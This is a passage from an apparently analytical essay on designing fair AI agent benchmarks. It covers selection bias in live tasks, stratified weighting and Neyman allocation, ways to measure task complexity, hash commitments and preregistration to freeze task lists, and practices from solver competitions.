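The percentages are also odd. With 30 tasks per website, each task is worth 3.3 points, so an agent could score 53.3% or 56.7% on Amazon but not the reported 55.7%. Of the twelve website scores in the table, only WebFactory-3B's 53.3% on Booking.com matches a whole number of tasks out of 30. Leaving out some tasks would not explain the Amazon score, because no whole number of successes out of 30 or fewer tasks gives 55.7%. Averaging over repeated runs could explain it, but if every agent had the same number of runs, each would need at least 23 to produce all twelve scores. Partial credit is another possibility, although Fan and colleagues define the completion rate as the percentage of tasks successfully completed. They do not mention repeated runs or partial credit for the live tasks.

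### The same agents on other tasks

Fan and colleagues also tested the four agents on 100 tasks of their own on the ten imitation websites, and on other researchers' public benchmarks. The table shows completion rates for the imitation and live websites, and its last two columns show success rates on two of the public benchmarks. The paper treats these success rates as a measure of individual actions, so only the agents' rankings can be compared across all the columns.

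| Agent | Imitation sites, operations | Imitation sites, finding information | Live sites | GUI-Act-Web | GUI-Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebFactory-3B | 71.8% | 67.3% | 53.4% | 84.2% | 40.9% |
| GUI-R1-3B | 68.2% | 64.6% | 37.0% | 76.3% | 41.3% |
| GPT-4o | 26.7% | 22.3% | 39.5% | 41.8% | 5.4% |
| QwenVL2.5-3B | 18.3% | 15.7% | 20.4% | 55.6% | 27.2% |

GUI-R1-3B led GPT-4o by more than 40 points on the imitation websites but trailed it by 2.5 points on the live ones. The 2.5-point gap is well within the noise, but losing a 40-point lead is too large a change to be noise. GPT-4o came second on the live tasks, third on the imitation websites and last on both public benchmarks.

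Too much else changed at the same time to credit the protocol with exposing a weakness in GUI-R1-3B that the other tasks had hidden. The live test used real websites instead of imitations, three kinds of website instead of ten, and no single-step tasks. The grading may have changed too. Harder tasks alone cannot explain the results, because GPT-4o scored higher on the live websites than on the imitations. The scaffold might have contributed, since GPT-4o often failed to find the right place to click on GUI-Odyssey, and a scaffold that labels the buttons on a page would help with that. The paper does not describe the scaffold GPT-4o had in either test.

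If WebFactory-3B led GUI-R1-3B mainly because the matched websites resembled the imitation websites it trained on, its lead should be largest on the imitation websites. It led by only about 3 points there, compared with 16 on the live websites. WebFactory-3B may have learned skills that transfer to real websites better than GUI-R1-3B's do. On the public benchmarks, whose tasks Fan and colleagues did not choose, it led by 8 points on GUI-Act-Web and was level on GUI-Odyssey.

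The researchers probably already have the data to separate some of these explanations. They could report the results for Shopping, Staybnb and Hotels alone, without the single-step tasks. Comparing those scores with the live ones would hold the kind of website and the approximate task length constant.

Measuring the protocol's effect would require a second set of live tasks. Another team could write 90 tasks for the same three websites using a different method, for example by having a language model propose tasks and keeping those that computer-use-preview completes. If the same four agents attempted both sets in the same week, with the same scaffolds and grading, researchers could attribute a difference in the agents' ranking or in the gaps between their scores to how the tasks were chosen, once they had ruled out chance. Fan and colleagues tested only one set of live tasks, so they describe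 a protocol for preventing selection bias but do not measure its effect.

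## Dividing tasks by stage of use and by complexity

Fan and colleagues divided their live tasks by stage and by number of steps, but they published only one completion rate per website for each agent. Results for each stage would let readers judge how well an agent suits someone who mostly searches, or someone who mostly makes bookings. Statisticians call this kind of division *stratification*. A benchmark builder sorts the target population into groups, decides how many tasks to take from each, and then picks them.

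Fixing the number of tasks of each type guarantees that every type is included. If 10% of users' tasks are action tasks, a random sample of 30 has about a 4% chance of containing none of them and an 18% chance of containing at most one. Reserving three of the 30 places for action tasks prevents this.

The groups also let the builder decide separately how many tasks of each kind to test and how much each kind should count. Let w be a group's weight, usually its share of the target population. Let p be the agent's success rate in the group and n the number of tasks tested there. Then

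score = Σ w·p

variance of the score = Σ w²·p(1 − p)/n

where the sums run over the groups and the weights add up to 1. The variance formula assumes that the builder draws tasks at random within each group. A pass-or-fail result on one random task has variance p(1 − p). Averaging n results divides that by n, and multiplying the average by w multiplies its variance by w².

If each group's share of the test equals its weight, the score is less noisy than one from a simple random sample of the same size, a textbook result that *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) restates. The variance falls by Σ w(p − p̄)²/N, where w is a group's weight, p is the agent's success rate in that group, p̄ is its overall success rate and N is the total number of tasks. Grouping therefore reduces noise most when the agent's success rate varies widely between groups, and not at all when the rate is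 the same in every group.

### When the weights decide the winner

Agents C and D have new success rates in this example. The last two columns show their scores with equal weights and with weights of 60% for discovery, 30% for refinement and 10% for action.

| Agent | Discovery | Refinement | Action | Equal weights | Weights of 60/30/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 80% | 50% | 20% | 50.0% | 65.0% |
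| D | 50% | 50% | 55% | 51.7% | 50.5% |

D leads by 1.7 points with equal weights, and C leads by 14.5 points with the other weights. Both sets of scores are correct, but for different users. A builder who chooses equal weights for simplicity still assumes that users need all three kinds of task equally often.

The formula for Huang's sign-flip radius, the measure of how vulnerable a lead is, looks like this for C:

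radius = the smallest possible Σ |new w − old w| such that Σ new w·(p for C − p for D) ≤ 0

The smallest change in weights that erases a lead moves weight from the group where the leader is furthest ahead to the group where it is furthest behind. C leads by 30 points on discovery and trails by 35 on action, so each point of weight moved from discovery to action cuts its overall lead by 0.65 points. Erasing its 14.5-point lead requires moving about 22 points of weight, which leaves weights of roughly 38/30/32. The radius is twice that shift, or about 0.45. If C led in every group, no weights could erase its lead, and the radius would be infinite.

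If usage data show that discovery makes up at least 55% of users' tasks, C leads D however the remaining weight is divided. Without usage data, a reader can't rule out weights that would put D ahead.

The radius treats the measured success rates as exact, which they are not. With 30 tasks in each group and independent results, the 95% interval for C's 14.5-point lead runs from just below zero to about 30 points. Huang therefore puts each pair of agents through a series of checks and applies the label from the first one that finds a problem:

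1. State the target weights and check that both agents have results in every group that counts. If they don't, the comparison is *unsupported*.
2. Where both expert and automatic grades exist, check that they pick the same winner. If they don't, the comparison is *verifier-sensitive*.
3. Reweight the scores and resample the tasks to get an interval for the difference. If the interval includes zero, or the difference is under 2 points, the comparison is *underpowered*.
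4. Compare the result with the published one. If the winner has changed, or the gap has moved by more than 2 points even after allowing for uncertainty, the comparison is *target-sensitive*. Otherwise it is *stable*.

Allowing for uncertainty in the last step makes a large difference. In simulations where one agent was better in every group, Huang's procedure gave the label "stable" in 99.7% of 300 runs. A simpler rule that used only the estimated change in the gap did so in 84.3%, because it counted noise as sensitivity to the weights.

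### Reweighting real leaderboards

When Huang weighted the repositories in SWE-bench Verified equally, some scores moved by as much as 12 points and a different submission ranked first among the 134. Live-SWE-agent with Claude 4.5 Opus had tied for first at 79.2% but fell to 76.8%. TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code fell from 78.8% to 78.0% and took the lead. But their 95% intervals overlap almost entirely, at 69.0% to 83.3% for Live-SWE-agent and 69.4% to 84.6% for TRAE.

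Of the 45 pairs of agents in the original top ten, Huang labeled only 5 stable. No pair had a clear winner once the intervals were widened to account for making 45 comparisons at once. The weights changed the estimated gap by at least 2 points in 31 of the pairs, but there was too little data to show that they changed which agent was better.

Equal weighting adds some of this noise. A repository with few tasks gets the same weight w as one with many, so its w²/n is much larger. The interval for Live-SWE-agent's reweighted score is about 14 points wide, compared with about 7 for an unweighted score of 79.2% on 500 tasks.

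In Huang's results on other leaderboards, reweighting also changed scores more than rankings. AgentRewardBench contains runs of four web agents on tasks from several benchmarks. Llama 3.3 has no runs on VisualWebArena, so all four agents can be compared only on the other three groups of tasks. Weighting those groups equally lowered every score, by up to 5.1 points, but left the order unchanged. On DataAgentBench, weighting each dataset equally changed scores by up to 9.2 points, but the same agent still ranked first.

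All these groups are based on where the tasks were found, such as a repository or an earlier benchmark. Agents may differ more by stage of use, as C and D do, and results grouped by repository can't show that.

### How many tasks to take from each group

A builder with a budget of N tasks can divide them equally, in proportion to the weights, or in the way that gives the lowest variance. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a short derivation of the lowest-variance split. The problem is to minimize Σ a/n while the values of n add up to N. Adding a multiplier λ for that condition and setting the derivative for each n to zero gives −a/n² + λ = 0, so n is proportional to √a. In the variance formula a is w²p(1 − p), and therefore

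n ∝ w·√(p(1 − p))

Statisticians call this *Neyman allocation*. It takes more tasks from groups that have larger weights and from groups where the agent's results vary more. The table applies each method to agent C, with 90 tasks and weights of 60/30/10.

| Method | Discovery | Refinement | Action | Standard error of C's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 54 | about 27 | about 9 | 5.03 points |
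| Equal | 30 | 30 | 30 | 5.22 points |
| Proportional | 54 | 27 | 9 | 4.56 points |
| Neyman | 50 | 31 | 9 | 4.53 points |

Neyman allocation, unlike equal and proportional allocation, requires an estimate of p, which normally means running an agent first. In this example, a pilot run would give an improvement of 0.03 points, and only for C. D's results vary almost equally in all three groups, so its best split is nearly proportional. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* also shows that proportional allocation minimizes an error bound that holds for any success rates, which makes it a sensible choice for a builder who hasn't run an agent.

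Noise from a small pilot can make estimated Neyman allocation less efficient than an equal split, according to earlier work cited in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026). For example, if the builder tries C on five discovery tasks, C has about a one-in-three chance of passing all five. If it does, the builder would conclude that C's results on discovery do not vary, and the formula would assign no further tasks to a group with 60% of the weight.

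Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, used a smaller model in place of a pilot. They had Qwen-3.5 2B answer each question in MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up test of academic knowledge, ten times. They grouped the questions by how much the meaning of the small model's answers varied, then used that model's consistency to estimate how variable the results of a larger model, Qwen-3.5 9B, would be in each group. They added a constant to every estimate to keep the formula from allocating too few questions to a group that looked uniform.

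Averaged over samples of 50 to 800 questions, the squared error with equal allocation was 90.9% of that with random sampling. It was 91.4% with proportional allocation and 83.7% with their method. After taking square roots, the typical error was 4% to 5% smaller than with random sampling for the two simple methods and about 9% smaller for theirs. Keeping models out of the design therefore gives up only a small gain, although agent runs are expensive enough that some builders will want it.

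A pilot run used only for allocation does not create selection bias. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any grouping and any allocation, as long as at least one item is drawn from each group, draws within groups are random, and each group keeps its proper weight. Reporting the plain average instead of the weighted one can introduce bias. With 30 tasks per group, C's plain average is 50%, but its score for users with weights of 60/30/10 is 65%.

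### A biased choice inside a group

*MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025), a comparison of ways for agents to interact with websites, sorts WebMall's 91 tasks into four groups that roughly follow the stages of a purchase. The groups are searches for specific products, searches from vague descriptions, searches for the cheapest offer, and transactions such as filling a cart and checking out. This grouping makes results easier to interpret, but it does not remove any selection bias introduced when Peeters and colleagues refined the tasks over several runs of their baseline agents.

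The covariance identity separates what stratification fixes from what it leaves alone. With fixed weights, the selection bias in the score is

bias ≈ Σ w·Cov(π, p)/mean(π)

with the covariance and the mean calculated inside each group. If a builder takes too many discovery tasks, the weights correct for it. If the builder takes the wrong action tasks, they don't.

Suppose half of all action tasks need a date picker, where C never succeeds and D succeeds 60% of the time. The other half change the contents of a cart, where C succeeds 40% of the time and D 50%. These rates average to the 20% and 55% in the earlier table. Suppose the builder uses C as the pilot agent, sees it fail every date-picker task, assumes those tasks are broken, and replaces them with more cart tasks. C's score on action doubles to 40%, and D's falls to 50%. With equal weights, C now leads overall by 6.7 points instead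 of trailing by 1.7. Every group still has its planned number of tasks, so a table of task counts would not reveal the problem.

Some tasks belong to more than one stage. WebMall's end-to-end tasks, for example, run from search to checkout. If a benchmark builder decides which stage to count them under after seeing the results, that choice could favor one agent. Defining a separate group for these tasks in advance avoids this problem.

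### Ways to define complexity

A benchmark builder can judge a task's complexity without running the agents under test, for example by the length of a correct solution, the time a person would need, or the number of conditions the result has to meet.

Solution length sorts tasks by difficulty fairly well. *InteractiveWorld* (2026), a test environment for interactive assistants, counted the actions in the best available reference solution for each of 120 tasks. It scaled the counts within each of six task families, from 0 for the shortest task to 1 for the longest. Across eight models, success fell by 43 percentage points from the shortest tasks to the longest, with a 95% interval of 29 to 58. The paper cautions that this is only an association, since longer tasks may differ in other ways. Solution length can still be measured without any tested model's results, provided that none of those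 models supplied the reference solutions.

Human judgments of difficulty are a weaker guide. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, 76.3% of the tasks predicted to be hard for people were also hard for agents. But only 11.1% of the tasks predicted to be easy for people were easy for agents, and 44.4% were hard. The researchers attribute this to the demands of reading and interacting with a screen. The percentages for the easy tasks are all multiples of one ninth, so there may have been as few as nine of these tasks. Agents did take more steps on tasks with longer human time estimates, so the estimates predicted how long an agent would work better than whether it would succeed.

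The number of conditions in a request is a suitable measure of complexity for shopping and travel tasks because users naturally state them. *DeepPlanning* (2026) adds a price range to shopping tasks at Level 2 and coupon timing at Level 3, and the accuracy of the three models examined fell from Level 1 to Level 3. But the count does not reflect how openly the user states each condition. In *EComAgentBench* (2026), another shopping benchmark, the number of implied requirements predicted difficulty better than the total number. GPT-5.4 met 88% of the requirements visible in the request but only about 70% of those it had to infer from the user's profile or find out by asking.

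Complexity can change the gaps between agents as well as their scores. The travel tasks in *COMPASS* (2025) all have at least five fixed requirements. When there were more than seven, GPT-5 and Claude still met them reliably, but most other models' performance dropped sharply. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes tests of six web agents choosing the right item from sets that also included plausible wrong ones. As the number of wrong items rose from one to three, computer-use agents from Anthropic and OpenAI kept about 90% of their success rate, while the other four lost between 26% and 49% of theirs. Doubling the weight of complex tasks in a benchmark would widen the lead of the agents that handle them well.

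Of the common measures of complexity, only agents' pass rates make the groups depend on which agents were tested. Ndzomga's *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* uses pass rates, recommending that benchmarks keep tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. Suppose a builder runs agent A from the earlier sections once on every task, then labels its successes "easy" and its failures "hard". When tested again, A scores 75% on the easy tasks and 37.5% on the hard ones, while B scores 55% and 67.5%. Easy tasks make up 60% of the population, and weighting the groups by their actual shares gives both agents their true score of 60%. If the builder weights the two groups equally, A drops to 56% and B rises to 61%. Benchmark builders often want extra weight on hard tasks, but here it puts A at a disadvantage because the hard group consists of tasks that A failed.

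### Why step counts can mislead

An agent's step count, like its pass rate, is a flawed basis for sorting tasks because it depends on how well that agent performs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the length a task requires from the length of a run, and notes that repeated failures can turn a 20-operation task into an 80-operation run. A builder who sorted tasks by pilot agents' step counts would therefore put tasks on which those agents kept making mistakes in the "long" group.

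Steps also differ in size between scaffolds. *ComponentBench* (2026) notes that one step in Browser Use can combine up to four basic actions. *Anchor* (2026), which tests agents on business software, analyzed each scaffold separately because the step counts were not comparable. A cutoff of five steps would therefore put the same task in different tiers depending on which scaffold's steps the builder counted.

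Counting the steps a person takes avoids these problems, but an agent may not take the same steps. The research group Epoch AI estimates that about 15% of the tasks in the original OSWorld need only a terminal. Agents can complete another 30% by replacing much of the clicking with terminal commands and Python scripts. An agent with a terminal might need only one short script for a task that takes a person 20 clicks, while an agent without a terminal would have to do all the clicking.

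A long run may contain few decisions that matter. In one example from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes, but only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the run. The paper therefore calls a task long only if the outcome depends on keeping track of earlier steps or recovering from problems. This definition is better than a step count but harder to apply consistently, because someone has to judge every task.

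Some builders leave out short tasks, as Fan and colleagues did with single-step ones. Their scores therefore support claims only about longer tasks. Suppose 40% of users' requests take one step and an agent completes half of the longer ones. Its success rate across all requests could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. If it leads a rival by 10 percentage points on the longer tasks, the rival would match its overall rate by scoring 15 points higher on the one-step tasks.

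Most agents probably do well on one-step tasks, which would put the true rate near the top of that range. But the benchmark contains no results to confirm this, and a comparison across all requests would be unsupported under Huang's procedure. Including a small group of one-step tasks would add little running time, and readers who don't care about them could set their weight to zero.

### The QBF Gallery

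In an experiment outside AI agents, *The QBF Gallery* (Lonsing, Seidl and Van Gelder, 2015) tested whether a ranking holds up when researchers draw new tasks from the same groups. It compared solvers for quantified Boolean formulas, which are programs that decide whether logical statements containing "for all" and "there exists" are true. A public library holds thousands of these formulas, sorted into families by origin, and solvers often do very well or very badly on a whole family. In one family of 18, three solvers solved every formula and three solved none, so a test with too many formulas from that family could easily rank the wrong solver first.

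The researchers drew seven test sets of 455 formulas, choosing six at random from each family, and ran eight solvers with a limit of 200 seconds per formula. The solvers finished in the same order on all seven sets, whether ranked by formulas solved or by a measure of running time. The order held even though third and fourth place were only two formulas apart on two of the sets.

Lonsing and colleagues suggest that the ranking was stable because the time limit was short and because stratification made the sets fairly similar to each other. They expected more variation with longer limits. The experiment had no unstratified sets for comparison, so it does not show how much the families contributed to that stability.

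A stable ranking can still depend on a choice that all the samples share. In a separate experiment on 276 formulas, the solver RAReQS ranked tenth of 12 on the original formulas, solving 79, and first after a program simplified them, solving 132. All seven stratified sets used the original formulas, so their rankings could agree perfectly and still poorly predict how the solvers would rank for someone who simplifies formulas first.

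### Choosing tasks from features known in advance

Information available before any run can also guide the choice of individual tasks. Several recent studies test this by selecting a subset of an existing benchmark and comparing its results with those from the full version. Because success means matching the full benchmark's results, a successful subset also reproduces any selection bias in the original.

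*Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) used published results from ten agent benchmarks, each with 12 to 101 agents. Its most accurate method, Category Partition, sorts tasks by features such as the code repository, the length of the description and whether it includes an error report. It then takes one task from each category in turn, starting with the longest, until it has the allotted number of tasks. The table shows the typical error in an agent's score, in percentage points, when each method chose 20% of the tasks.

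| Benchmark | Random | Category Partition |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| USACO (competitive programming) | 4.2 | 13.8 |

Category Partition had a lower error than random sampling on seven of the ten benchmarks. Asgari and colleagues report that its advantage is statistically significant, but their test treats every agent on a benchmark as a separate case, even though the agents all ran the same chosen tasks. Seven wins is weak evidence with only ten task lists, two of which overlap, because a fair coin would come up heads at least seven times in ten about 17% of the time.

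The bad result on USACO probably comes from taking tasks from each category in turn without reweighting them, which greatly overrepresents rare categories. In SWE-bench Verified, 30 of the 89 categories contain a single task, and those 30 tasks are 6% of the benchmark but 30% of the chosen 100. This did little harm there, presumably because agents do about as well on the rare categories as on the common ones, which is apparently not the case on USACO. The preference for long tasks is a less likely cause, since choosing the longest tasks without any categories gave an error of only 5.5 points. Weighting each category by its share of the full benchmark would be an easy way to check.

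Tasks chosen without looking at agents' results can still give biased scores. Asgari and colleagues also had a language model rate the difficulty of each task on several factors, without seeing any agent's results, and then chose the hardest. On SWE-bench Verified, the typical error in the agents' scores was 25.8 points. The typical agent failed 53 of the 100 chosen tasks, compared with 27 of 100 random ones. This method helps a developer looking for bugs, but it biases the estimated score because tasks that agents fail are more likely to be chosen. Choosing tasks that about half of the other agents had passed gave an error of 12.6 points.

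In *Scales++*, Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025) worked with single questions. GPT-4o rated how much each question demanded of 16 skills and kinds of knowledge, such as logical reasoning. The researchers grouped questions with similar ratings and chose one from the middle of each group. They then estimated a model's score on the full set of questions by weighting its result on each chosen question by the size of that question's group, and combining the weighted score with a prediction from the ratings.

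The method had an average error of 3.2 points when it used 0.25% of the 28,659 questions in the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six tests, compared with 4.2 for random sampling. With 2% of the questions, both had an error of 1.4 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the method cut the error from 5.3 points to 3.5 with a 1% sample, though on only six models. It is therefore most useful when a builder can run very few questions. Bean and colleagues also released a small version of the exam containing the questions that had best predicted scores, so the models' results did influence that list.

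Those two studies measure errors in scores, while *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (Gusev and Zaytsev, 2026) measures rankings and chooses whole datasets instead of individual tasks. One of its methods starts with the most unusual dataset and repeatedly adds the one that differs most from those already chosen. For programs that classify time series, five of 112 datasets were enough for a rank correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking. Random choice was already good, with an average correlation of about 0.92 over subsets of 2 to 20 datasets, compared with about 0.95 for this method. The gain was similar for language tasks. For recommender systems, which suggest products or films, random choice did just as well, probably because the available features were of little use for predicting which programs would do well on which data.

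Preserving the overall order of models is also different from finding the best one. On the language tasks, the same method beat random choice on rank correlation but did worse on mean reciprocal rank, which measures how close to the top the best model stays. Random datasets would have been better for someone who only wanted to know which model to buy.

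## Fixing the task set before any agent runs

Careful grouping does little good if the builder can still swap tasks after seeing results, as in the date-picker example. Fixing the list before the measured runs prevents this, and a dated copy lets outsiders confirm that the list hasn't changed.

A full procedure would run in this order:

1. State the target population, the groups, and the weight and number of tasks for each group.
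2. Have people write the tasks without seeing any agent's attempts at them.
3. Have other people complete each task from its written instructions alone.
4. Fix the grader, the number of attempts, the time and step limits, what a scaffold may contain, and the rules for excluding or replacing a task.
5. Deposit all of this with an outside registry that records the date.
6. Run every agent on the whole list.
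7. Report the result of every task, and name the rule behind each removal.

Exclusion rules should depend only on things a person can check without knowing any agent's score. One such rule is "remove a task if a person cannot open the website on the day of the run." The rule "remove unreasonable tasks" is too vague, because researchers could decide which tasks are unreasonable after seeing the results. Reporting the removed tasks lets readers recalculate the scores with those tasks counted as failures.

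Fixing the list does not make it representative, because the authors' first choice of tasks can still favor one agent.

### What a hash commitment proves

A builder may want to keep the tasks secret until the runs are over, so that developers cannot train on them. A *hash commitment* fixes the list without revealing it. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a fingerprint of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. The builder publishes the fingerprint before the runs and the file afterward, so anyone can recompute the fingerprint and check that the list has not changed.

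*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines the two properties that cryptographers require of a commitment. *Binding* means that the builder cannot later open the commitment to a different file, and *hiding* means that the fingerprint reveals nothing about the file. A plain hash hides a file poorly if people can guess its contents. For example, if the file records only which of two versions a builder chose for each of 12 tasks, anyone could hash all 4,096 possible files and find the match. The usual solution, described in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), is to add a random string, called a nonce, before hashing.

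The same paper explains how to commit to a whole collection and reveal one item at a time. A benchmark builder would hash each task, then repeatedly hash the results in pairs until one hash remains. With 1,000 tasks, ten further hashes are enough to prove that a task was on the list. The builder could then publish a few sample tasks and keep the rest secret.

A matching hash proves only that the file did not change, so evidence of the date has to come from somewhere else. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) stores each test plan's hash in the plan's own header, and a program compares the plan with that hash whenever someone edits the project. This catches accidental changes, but a person who changed both the plan and the header would pass the check. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), a study of agent memory, deposited a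 package externally before the first model call, containing the prompts, the schedule, the exclusion policy and the analysis program.

A lock also covers only the files the builder puts in it. In *SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark of long experiments, the software refused to start unless 167 files matched their hashes. But the lock did not include the documents describing the research plan. The researchers recorded hashes for those documents afterwards, from a version they had uploaded before the run.

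A hash of the task list does not prove that nobody tried an agent beforehand. A builder could test an agent for a month, keep the tasks that suit it, and then publish a valid hash. The builder could also commit to five lists and reveal only the one with the most convenient results, although a registry that shows every deposit would expose this.

*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) describes a similar problem with blind grading, in which outsiders cannot verify an operator's claim that a test was blind. It proposes that each judge model submit a hash of its verdict to a blockchain before the answer's author is revealed. This establishes the order of events inside the system, but the blockchain has no record of trials conducted elsewhere.

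Showing that nobody tried an agent on the tasks therefore requires evidence about who had access to the agents or the tasks. The task authors might have no access to the ranked agents, or an outside supervisor might hold the tasks and log every run. The deposit date also helps if a company releases an agent after it, because a benchmark builder independent of the company could not have tried that agent beforehand, but could have tried its predecessor.

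Researchers can at least disclose what they had seen. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents keep a stable identity, lists the data its researchers had inspected before each lock. They had read earlier outputs before changing how they delivered the tests to the agents, so they call their results "reruns of a frozen benchmark contract" rather than first runs. Readers can learn more about possible selection bias from this disclosure than from a hash.

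### AGIBenchmark's freeze

*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the most detailed accounts of freezing an agent benchmark. It tests 15 open-weight models on 24 invented tasks, such as booking a train journey or matching invoices to purchase orders. The tasks are divided into eight equally weighted groups of three.

Each model attempts every task twice, once with the final information from the start and once with a correction along the way. Twelve tasks involve an action that changes something, such as a booking. Each model attempts these tasks two more times, and both times the system's first reply to the action is unclear. The action went through in one of these runs but not in the other. This makes 72 runs per model and 1,080 in all.

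The team wrote down the main score, the planned comparisons and their denominators on November 13, 2026. The coordinator froze the test package at 18:53 on November 21, and the measured runs began later that evening. The lock covers the task code, scaffold software, resource limits and models, and a run cannot start if the code differs from the frozen version. A secret random string, stored in the lock only as a hash, determines in which of the two unclear-reply runs the action succeeded. The dates come from the project's own records, which are weaker evidence than an outside deposit.

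Before the freeze, the team checked the tasks with scripts instead of having people complete them. A reference solution had to pass every task, and 147 deliberately wrong solutions each had to fail for the intended reason. Four reviewers also checked whether the graders would reject any valid solutions or accept any shortcuts.

The team then ran all 72 task versions with a pilot model, Qwen3 8B, which was not one of the 15. They looked for software faults and did not inspect its scores. They found two error messages that did not explain how to correct a rejected command, and the model had responded by repeating the same faulty command several times. The team rewrote the messages without changing any scoring rule, replayed the 72 runs through the new code to confirm that nothing else had changed, and reran the six affected versions.

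The pilot model was related to three of the 15 ranked models, which are newer Qwen models. If those three tend to issue the same faulty commands as the pilot model, the clearer messages help them more than the others. The effect is probably small, because the repair changed two messages and would help any agent that made those mistakes.

The ranked models influenced the resource limits more directly. Before the freeze, each model ran a practice task from a separate set of eight that never counts toward the scores. The practice runs showed that the output limit was cutting off successful work, so the team raised it. The higher limit favors models that write out long reasoning, but it did not affect which tasks were on the list.

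The frozen rules mattered once the measured runs began. One operator split the work among five rented machines, contrary to the plan, and 11 runs were done twice. Eight of those pairs ran on machines with different graphics drivers, and the two runs differed in all eight. In five of these pairs, the runs had different scores or different records of whether the correction reached the agent. The operator had already decided which machine's copy would count, so the outcomes did not affect the choice.

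One small Nvidia model often wrote its commands in a format that the server software did not recognize, which ended 60 of its 72 runs. Zhu, Wang and colleagues counted these runs as failures, as the rules required, and explained the cause. The model's score of zero on the 24 basic tasks is therefore weak evidence about its ability to do them. Changing the rule for this model would have been reasonable, but it would have meant deciding, after seeing the results, which failures deserved a second chance.

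### Vaccaro's template

Researchers can also commit to a plan in a public registry, which is called *preregistration*. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for behavioral experiments in which AI models replace human participants, and much of it applies to benchmarks too. Before collecting data, researchers specify exact model versions, word-for-word prompts, limits on time, output and retries, and how they will treat refusals and malformed answers. They also declare that data collection has not begun.

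The template's most useful requirement for a benchmark is the history of pilot testing. Researchers must state which models they tried, how many prompt versions they tested, and whether early results shaped the final hypotheses. Vaccaro lists task selection among the choices that researchers can adjust until they get the result they expect. Benchmark builders could similarly disclose the tasks they discarded during piloting.

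Vaccaro also allows designs that change in stages, provided the researchers write the decision rule first. In one example, they switch to harder items from a backup set if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. In a benchmark, such a rule makes the selection visible, but the selection can still do harm. Replacing only the tasks that the pilot agent passed would be adversarial filtering, even with a registered rule. Switching the whole set based on the average score is safer, because no task is kept or removed based on its own result.

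Vaccaro argues that preregistration matters even when AI experiments are cheap, because low cost makes it easier to try many versions and report one. Vaccaro quotes economists who doubt its value when an experiment takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar. To show how much results can depend on the version chosen, Vaccaro tested whether an initial number pulls a model's later estimates toward it, using 2,430 combinations of models, prompts, questions and analysis rules. The results ranged from an effect in the opposite direction to one stronger than people usually show.

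Another objection is that researchers can explore first and register only what worked. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can lie about their pilots, but argues that a dated record makes this riskier. Sharing code does not solve the problem, because others can repeat the final experiment but cannot see the earlier versions. Similarly, a published task list does not show the discarded tasks.

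Preregistered studies in psychology tend to report smaller effects and more null results. Vaccaro takes this as early evidence that preregistration works. The evidence is indirect, since researchers who preregister may also be more careful in other ways.

### Solver competitions

Competitions between solvers, the programs that test whether logical formulas can be satisfied, can fix the entrants first and choose the problems afterwards, which agent benchmarks rarely do. The rules in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026) set June 10 as the deadline for final solvers. The organizers then use a published program to draw problems at random from a public library.

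The program's random seed combines numbers submitted by the entrants with the opening value of a New York Stock Exchange index after the deadline, so that nobody can control which problems are drawn. The rules also fix how many problems come from each category. A category of 5,000, for example, contributes 900. Before each run, another program slightly scrambles the files so that a solver cannot recognize them by their wording. SMT-COMP followed a similar order in 2025, when it froze the problem library on May 31, closed entries on June 27 and drew the seed on June 30.

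A random draw removes the organizers' influence over which problems are chosen, but any bias in the library remains. Winterer and colleagues also let organizers remove "inappropriate or uninteresting" problems, and in the main track they drop those that every solver finished within a second in 2018–2024, which would hide a new solver's failures on those problems.

The SAT Competition, for solvers of a simpler kind of formula, requires each team in its main track to supply 20 new problems, according to its *Benchmarks* rules. At least ten must take MiniSat, an older solver, more than a minute and be solvable by the team's own solver within an hour. This solvability filter favors the team's solver, though every team gets the same opportunity. If several teams build on the same solver, their problems may all suit its strengths. In *A Framework for Generating Informative Benchmark Instances*,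 Dang, Akgün and Nightingale (2022) say that inviting entrants' problems reduces bias somewhat but is laborious and only a partial solution.

SAT Competition (2026) published its selection program on March 17, before problems were due on April 19 and solvers on April 26. The competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* bar teams from changing or withdrawing a solver after the final deadline. The ban on withdrawal keeps developers from publishing only the comparisons that went well, which freezing the task list would not prevent.

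Model counting competitions, in which solvers count the ways to satisfy a formula, keep half of their problems private. The organizers choose 200 problems per track, release the even-numbered ones for testing, and rank solvers on the odd-numbered ones (Fichte and Hecher, 2024, *The Model Counting Competitions 2021–2023*). They also publish SHA-256 checksums for the collected files, which let readers confirm that they have the right files. The checksums do not prove that the selection was fixed beforehand, because the organizers assembled the archives after the events.

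In 2021 the organizers sorted problems by how long five existing solvers took to solve them. They warned that this could give existing techniques an "incalculable advantage". In 2022 they switched to random sampling within each collection of problems. Before sampling, they still removed problems that the original SharpSAT solver could finish in a minute. This could have penalized its descendant, SharpSAT-TD, which nevertheless won the main track in 2023.

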